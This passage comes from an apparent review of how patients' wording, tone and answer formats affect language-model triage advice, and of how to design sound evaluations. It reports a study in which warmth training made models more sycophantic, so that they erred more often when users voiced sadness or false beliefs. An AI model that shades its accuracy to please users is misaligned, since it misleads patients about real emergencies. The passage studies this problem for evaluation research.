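| Coherence | It is logically consistent and survives rephrasing that keeps the meaning | "Rest relieves it" scores the same as "it goes away when I sit down" |
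| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works across subjects | The probe also works for headaches and pregnancy |
| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output | Artificially lowering the score makes the advice less urgent |

No single criterion is enough to show that a model represents truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained accurate truth probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Haller and colleagues later found that probes trained on negated statements classified them well, so the drop probably came from the probes rather than the model's representations. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because a probe could pass it by tracking "most Westerners believe this", which behaves logically in much the same way as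 "this is true".

Uniformity matters partly because it makes a model's beliefs easier for researchers to read. A model might track danger one way for heart problems and another for pregnancies and still give good advice. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that the direction that represents truth differs even between closely related kinds of statement.

Some philosophers think that belief requires no particular internal representation. They infer beliefs from behaviour, as economists do when they infer what someone expects from the bets they accept. On that view, a change in a model's answers counts more directly against its having a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can settle whether a language model has a belief, partly because a model has no obvious use for the money it might win on a bet.

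On either view, inferring that a model has no belief because its answer changed is weak reasoning, since the same reasoning would imply that people have no beliefs. A histrionic manner swayed Birdwell's internists, and vivid suffering swayed the people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey, but nobody would conclude that the internists had no beliefs about hearts or that the people surveyed had none about right and wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people's beliefs are imperfectly coherent but coherent enough for the idea of belief to be useful.

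A model's answer depends on its beliefs, its threshold and, as Huang's experiments showed, the format of the question.

A coherent model only has to give the same answer to messages that mean the same thing. Adding "I'm terrified" to a list of symptoms changes what the message means, so a model can rate the situation as more worrying without being inconsistent.

The comparison with people shouldn't excuse all sensitivity to phrasing. All four criteria come in degrees, and if a model's verdicts depend too much on phrasing, attributing a belief to it no longer helps predict them. This may often be true of the small models in this literature. Steady answers don't prove that a model has a belief either, since a chatbot that gave everyone the same advice wouldn't need to represent anyone's illness.

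### What in training could cause it?

Models may be sensitive to phrasing because style and topic go together in the text they learn from. "Please help" probably appears more often near emergencies than near questions about hiccups, and "it's probably nothing" more often near minor complaints. A model trained to predict text would likely learn such associations because they improve its predictions. It could then respond to an alarmed tone without representing a speaker at all. This explanation is plausible but conjecture. To test it, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with and without the association, which is expensive.

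There is more evidence about text that resembles exams and reference works, but it is correlational. Haller and colleagues found that a statement's truth was usually easier to read from a model when the model assigned the statement a higher probability. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, they confirmed that the more probable statements contained phrases that were more common in that text. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that paraphrasing school science questions lowered the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models by 6 to 10 points. A model trained on many exam questions might well do worse when a question is no longer worded like one.

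Two of Haller's own results don't fit this explanation. Translation into French and Spanish made the truth much harder to read without making the statements more surprising. Topics with less surprising statements were also no more robust to rewording, so adding more text about a topic might not help.

The best causal evidence concerns warmth. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 70B, on the rewritten replies. Then they compared each warm model with its original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical exam questions.

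| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between rows mean little. On the medical questions alone, warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the effect of warmth training. The study did not include fear, the emotion most relevant to the patient who writes "I'm terrified".

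To check whether the extra training itself was responsible, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than before. Except for the smallest, the warm models also did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests, so they had not become worse at everything. A system prompt asking for warmth had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

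Because the researchers changed the training and observed the result, the experiment shows that warmth training can make a model's accuracy depend more on the user's mood. Ordinary chatbots may have become sensitive to tone for other reasons, since developers usually combine several kinds of training. The warm and cold replies used in the experiment may also have differed in more than warmth.

Researchers also don't know why warmth has this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that learns from human conversation learns the two together. They also suggest that people who rate chatbots' answers may reward warmth over correctness. They tested neither idea. The comparison of Llama 3.1 versions by Cheung, Maier and Lieder also points to chatbot training as a cause of bias, but that training involves many changes at once,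 and we can't tell from the comparison which of them was responsible.

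## How should an evaluation sample the ways people really phrase things?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that the system under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. Critics soon argued that the test's format had produced much of this figure. The dispute is about answer formats as much as wording, but it shows how strongly a test's design can affect the result.

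The 51.6% is 33 errors in 64 responses to the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, and most of the errors were in the asthma case. Every message followed a template with headings such as "My situation" and instructions to use only the information in the message and reply with a short explanation, one of four letters and a confidence score. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question. Some explanations were more cautious than the letters. In one response about ketoacidosis, ChatGPT Health chose "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" but told the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed.

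### With and without the exam instructions

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, report two studies of this objection. In their March 2026 study, they gave 17 scenarios to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose the correct level of urgency 63.6% of the time with exam-style instructions like those above, and 70.1% without them.

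The messages behind both figures were patient-style and only the instructions around them differed, although the paper presents the result as an advantage for patient-style messages. With the exam instructions, the models did best on the structured wording (68.0%), slightly worse on a realistic patient's message (66.1%) and worst on a minimal one (61.2%). The minimal messages also contained less information, because they left out measurements.

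One asthma case produced a much larger difference. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered the same message in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

The March study has several weaknesses. Language models generated the scenarios under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis case was much more obvious than the original because the patient had gone three days without insulin and had fruity-smelling breath. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 converted the free-text answers into letters, although both were also among the models tested. Removing the exam instructions also removed the system prompt, so either change could have helped. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was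 unavailable in their region.

### The result reversed

In a later version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the 60 original cases and varied the wording and the answer format separately. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each case in its original wording and in a patient's wording meant to keep every fact. With each wording, the models either chose a letter or answered freely.

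| Wording | Answer | Correct, all cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The patient's wording raised accuracy by 2.6 points when the models chose from lettered options and lowered it by 1.9 when they wrote their own answers. A researcher who tested only one format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of wording in the other.

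The asthma result also did not hold for the original case. When the original asthma message was reworded as a patient might write it, without measurements, none of the 12 free-text answers counted as recommending emergency care. When the message kept its original wording and the model had to answer with a letter, 4 of 12 answers did.

None of the answers behind the 50% in the last row told an emergency patient to stay at home. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale had no level for "today", so the two models that judged the answers had to choose between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", and they often chose the latter. When the same message required a letter as the answer, all 12 answers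 were "emergency department now".

Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, because each format produced a new response. They also withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation generally rescues performance. In the March title they had blamed the format, "not model capability", but they changed that phrase to "not only model capability" in the new one.

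Forcing a letter answer instead of allowing free text doesn't consistently raise or lower other models' accuracy. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* used an earlier set of patient-style messages for the same 60 cases. Free text raised the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy by 16.7 points and lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's by 10.

Reassuring wording also affects models differently. In the March study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran all 16 variants of the original asthma and ketoacidosis messages, without measurements, on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in all 8 messages without a friend's reassurance but in only 1 of the 8 with it. For asthma, it did so in 5 of the 8 messages without reassurance and 2 of the 8 with it. ChatGPT Health had shown no such effect in clear emergencies,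 so a study of that system alone would have missed it.

### What the researchers and OpenAI replied

Ramaswamy's team seems not to have published a reply to Fraile Navarro's group, but it had already answered a similar objection during peer review. One reviewer wrote that real patients wouldn't use such prompts and suggested letting the model answer freely. In the published review file of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the researchers replied that they had made the model choose a letter so that the scoring would be reproducible. They confirmed that they had tried only one template, and they added the forced choice to the paper's limitations.

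They also argued that the 51.6% is probably a lower bound, because real messages are less complete and less organised than theirs. The later study slightly supports this, since accuracy was lowest when models answered patients' messages freely. But a real patient can answer questions, which might raise accuracy. The net effect is unknown, so the evidence doesn't establish that the figure is a lower bound.

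Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* quotes a response that a member of OpenAI's health team posted on X. OpenAI had rerun the published cases and let the model respond naturally. In over 80% of the apparently concerning cases, the model asked for more context. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this result, and a model that asks for context can still fail to recognise an emergency. For example, it could ask how long the wheezing has lasted and then advise waiting until tomorrow.

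### What real users leave out

In the randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, participants chose their own words. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined being the patient, consulted a chatbot or their usual sources, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups of participants completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024.

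| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, most of whom used a search engine or a trusted website, chose the level of care about equally well, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

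The table shows two kinds of failure. Models named a relevant condition far less often in conversation than when they had the full scenario, so they were missing some of the information they needed. Participants then failed to use many of the good suggestions the models did make. An evaluation that only rewords complete cases can't detect either failure, because every fact is already in the message and nobody has to act on the reply.

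Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One person with gallstones didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

In the most striking example of inconsistency in the paper, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in what the paper calls "very similar messages". GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. But only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The first participant's omission meant that the messages differed in content, although a stiff neck and sensitivity to light were already good reasons for urgent care.

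Models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions poorly predicted how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got the scenario right.

### Where the phrasings can come from

Model-written paraphrases are cheap to produce and let researchers change one feature at a time, but they sometimes change the meaning unintentionally. In the later study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the instructions prohibited adding or removing facts, but a physician found that 8 of the 60 rewrites had altered the urgency or content, and the researchers replaced all eight. Four had softened signs of urgency, and another had made the speaker a relative of the patient.

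Even the corrected messages don't isolate the effect of writing in a patient's voice. The published example, about ketoacidosis, now ends with the patient "worried" that the results "might mean something serious". The original contains questions about what the results mean and how urgently to act, but no worry, so the new version adds emotion as well as everyday language. It also keeps every laboratory value, including "something called the anion gap", which few patients would type out.

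Simulated users can hold a whole conversation, but they tend to be too cooperative and too much alike. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the rates for real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

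The simulated patients' scores also only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult, and for naming conditions they showed no detectable relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the lack of variety is clear. A simulated patient is given the full case, whereas a person may forget a symptom or not realise that it matters. Telling simulated patients to be guarded doesn't necessarily solve this, since Bentley and colleagues' simulated users often disclosed more or less than intended.

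Forum posts contain people's own words, including jokes, digressions and spelling mistakes. But people write them for strangers, and someone in an emergency is less likely to post and wait for answers. Researchers rarely learn the writer's diagnosis, so doctors must judge the urgency from the post alone. Old posts may also be in a model's training data.

Another option is to rebuild patients' messages from existing medical conversations. Hua and colleagues did this for the 500 cases in *CARE-BENCH*, using consultations and patients' messages with clinicians' follow-up questions. They found no existing collection that recorded both what a patient had disclosed at each turn and the right action, so they had GPT-5.5 rewrite the material as messages that revealed the facts in stages. People reviewed the cases GPT-5.5 flagged. The facts come from the source conversations, but the phrasing and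 order are partly GPT-5.5's.

Chat logs that users have agreed to share come closest to the messages a chatbot receives, and they can show how common each kind of message is. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or condition. Such questions became more common in the evening and at night. But people with embarrassing problems may refuse to share their logs, and removing personal details can also remove medical ones. Logs usually don't record the eventual diagnosis either.

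Tests with live participants show what people omit and how they respond to a model's questions. But the participants in Bean and colleagues' trial weren't ill and had read a doctor's description of the symptoms. The researchers acknowledge that the trial didn't capture the urgency and stress of a real illness. A healthy volunteer has little reason to write "I'm terrified" or "I feel silly asking", so the trial is much better evidence about the facts people leave out than about the emotions they express.

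No single source is enough. A sensible design would use shared logs to estimate how often each phrasing occurs, live participants to find out what people leave out, and versions written for the test to make controlled comparisons.

### Building a set of messages

To test how models respond when patients play down their symptoms, a researcher can start with the ways patients do this in recorded consultations, such as saying they first assumed an ordinary cause. Some of these would need adapting for typed messages, and shared chat logs may contain others that don't occur in speech.

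The next step is to estimate how often people use each device. Two people could independently label a random sample of health messages. If a device occurs in 5% of messages, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 examples, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Where medical outcomes are available, the researcher should count each device separately for patients who had an emergency and those who didn't. Those counts would help determine how much "it's probably nothing" should change an estimate of risk.

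Each case then needs two kinds of new version, minimal pairs and natural retellings. A minimal pair tests whether a device changes the answer. For example, the researcher might add only "It's probably nothing" to the message about chest tightness. Since any extra text can change an answer, the researcher would also test an equally long remark unrelated to the symptom. Natural retellings test whether the change still appears when several features occur together. To produce them, people could read the facts, put them away and write to the chatbot as they normally would.

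Clinicians must check that each rewrite keeps the urgency of its source. The physician who reviewed Fraile Navarro's rewrites did not know how the models had answered, but compared each rewrite directly with its source. This is a good way to find missing facts but a less suitable way to find changes in urgency, because someone who knows that two messages are meant to match may treat them alike.

A better check would give each clinician only one version of a case and ask how urgent it is, without revealing that other versions exist. *Sense and Sensitivity* collected its physicians' answers this way. The check needs many clinicians or many cases. If four of five clinicians who read the plain version would see the patient today, and three of five who read the minimising version would, the difference could easily be chance.

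Versions that do change clinicians' judgments are still useful as a separate set, where the model's advice should change too.

### Letting the model ask

In the later study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60% of the free-text answers recommended more urgent care only under conditions that depended on information the model hadn't been given, such as a glucose reading. At least 37% included a direct question to the patient. The test ended after that first answer, so it counted an opening question as final advice.

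Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that no simulated patient has to improvise them. If the model asks whether the tightness ever comes on at rest, it gets the same answer in every run. The script also needs replies for questions the researcher didn't expect, including a plain "I don't know". The scripted patient can also argue with the advice, as the users in *SIM-UT* did.

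The scoring should allow a clarifying question to count as a correct answer. *CARE-BENCH* does this by making a request for more information one of its four actions. Hua and colleagues told 11 models to be brief, safe and action-oriented. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the models' answers made that their main action. The rest often recommended care too early. OpenAI's figure of over 80% counts any request for context, even if it isn't the reply's main point.

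Researchers also have to check the judges. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 and two critical care clinicians scored the output of two triage tools. The correlations between their scores averaged only about 0.19. But the clinicians gave one tool an average of 5.75 out of 6, and when nearly every score is high, there is little variation to correlate.

Sometimes the answer key is the problem. The two model judges in Fraile Navarro's later study disagreed on 11.5% of answers to patients' messages. A physician re-examined 15 contested answers from a sample chosen to be difficult. The physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had literally recommended, but chose an urgency within the answer key's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases. The physician didn't agree with the key that the patient with the asthma attack, the case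 that accounts for most of the 51.6%, needed the emergency department.

### Phrasings, runs or cases?

Multi-prompt evaluation means testing each question in several forms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues trace the concern behind it to 2024 studies by Sclar and colleagues, on models' sensitivity to prompt formatting, and by Zheng and colleagues, on their unreliability on multiple-choice questions. These studies varied how researchers laid out the question. More recent designs, such as *Sense and Sensitivity* and Fraile Navarro's four formats, also vary what the patient writes.

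*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* tested each of 60 messages with the four levels of urgency assigned to the letters A to D in all 23 orders other than the original. This raised the small Gemma model's accuracy with letters to about the level it had reached in free text. A test with one fixed order would have made the model look worse at triage than it was.

Every extra version costs money, so a researcher has to decide whether to add phrasings, runs or cases. Suppose there are *n* cases, with *k* phrasings of each case and *r* runs of each phrasing. The standard error of the average accuracy, which measures its likely sampling error, is

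SE = √(*v*c/*n* + *v*p/(*nk*) + *v*r/(*nkr*)).

Here *v*c is the variance between cases, *v*p the variance between phrasings of the same case, and *v*r the variance between runs of the same phrasing. In an invented example, *v*c is 0.10 and the other two are 0.05 each. Each design in the table uses 1,000 model responses.

| Cases | Phrasings per case | Runs per phrasing | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
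| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.033 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.014 |

For the first design, the standard error is √(0.10/100 + 0.05/100 + 0.05/1,000) = √0.00155 = 0.039. Repeated runs reduce only the last term, while ten phrasings reduce the last two, so ten phrasings are a better use of the same number of responses. But even unlimited phrasings of 100 cases would leave a standard error of 0.032, because the cases are only a sample. Adding new cases helps most, although clinicians must establish the correct answer for each one, while another run costs almost nothing.

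The formula assumes that the phrasings of each case are an independent sample. If every case uses the same "anxious" template, a peculiarity of that template affects all the cases, and adding cases won't remove it. If average accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of 10 points, this adds 0.01/*k* under the square root. The standard error then rises from 0.039 to 0.107 with one template, and from 0.033 to 0.046 with ten. Many published tests of tone use a single set of instructions for each style, so their margins of error are probably too small if readers apply the results to anxious or hedged messages in general.

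A comparison between two tellings should use the same cases for both, so that the difficulty of the cases cancels out. In the invented example, with 100 cases and one run of each telling, the standard error of the difference is 0.045 when the tellings share cases and would be 0.063 if they didn't.

An evaluation still needs some repeated runs to measure the noise. A practical compromise is to use many phrasings and run a random subset of them several times.

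### Average and worst phrasing

The average also depends on how common each phrasing is. In another invented example, a model is more accurate with plain messages than with hedged or minimising ones.

| Phrasing | Share of messages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 90% |
| Hedged | 30% | 80% |
| Minimising | 20% | 60% |

The overall accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 = 81%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each phrasing, the model would score 77%. In a community where half the messages were minimising and a fifth were plain, it would score 72%. Evaluators should therefore publish the accuracy for each phrasing, so that others can weight the results by how often each phrasing occurs in their own setting.

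Evaluators should also report accuracy on the worst phrasing, which is 60% here. Someone who habitually plays things down will get that accuracy every time they ask for help, so the 81% average overstates how well the model works for them.

The lowest score among several phrasings needs a correction for chance. If a model is 80% accurate with each of ten phrasings, and the researcher tests each one on 25 different cases, the lowest score will typically be about 68% by chance alone. To avoid this error, the researcher can use half the cases to find the worst phrasing and the other half to measure its accuracy.

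### Stability, direction and people

An evaluation should report the flip rate alongside the rate of change between identical runs. It should also report accuracy, because a more consistent tool can be less accurate. Heerschap and colleagues ran 40 emergency cases 20 times each through a prompted language model and a version with added rules. The rule-based version assigned each case the same level of urgency in every run, while the prompted model chose its most common level in 85% of runs. But in a separate test with 10,030 cases, the rule-based version was right only 42.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the prompted model, and it under-triaged more than twice as many patients.

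An evaluation should also report the direction of the changes separately for different kinds of case. In Fraile Navarro's later study, the judges recorded 137 instances of under-triage and 170 of over-triage across all the free-text answers to patients' messages, which suggests a slight excess of caution. Over-triage was more than twice as common as under-triage when the messages included measurements (76 instances against 34), but slightly less common when they described symptoms alone (94 against 103). People at home often have no measurements to report, so the overall total would misrepresent the advice they might receive.

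These figures need to be compared with a human baseline, and two would be useful. The first is the advice of clinicians who read the same messages under the same rules and had no part in setting the answer key. If they change their advice as often as the model does when a patient sounds frightened, the model's sensitivity is at least not unusual.

The other baseline is what people would do without the chatbot. Bean's control group provides it, but few tests of wording include one. A model might give slightly worse advice to someone who writes "it's probably nothing" and still help if that person would otherwise have stayed at home. To find out, researchers would have to measure both what the reply recommends and what people decide after reading it.
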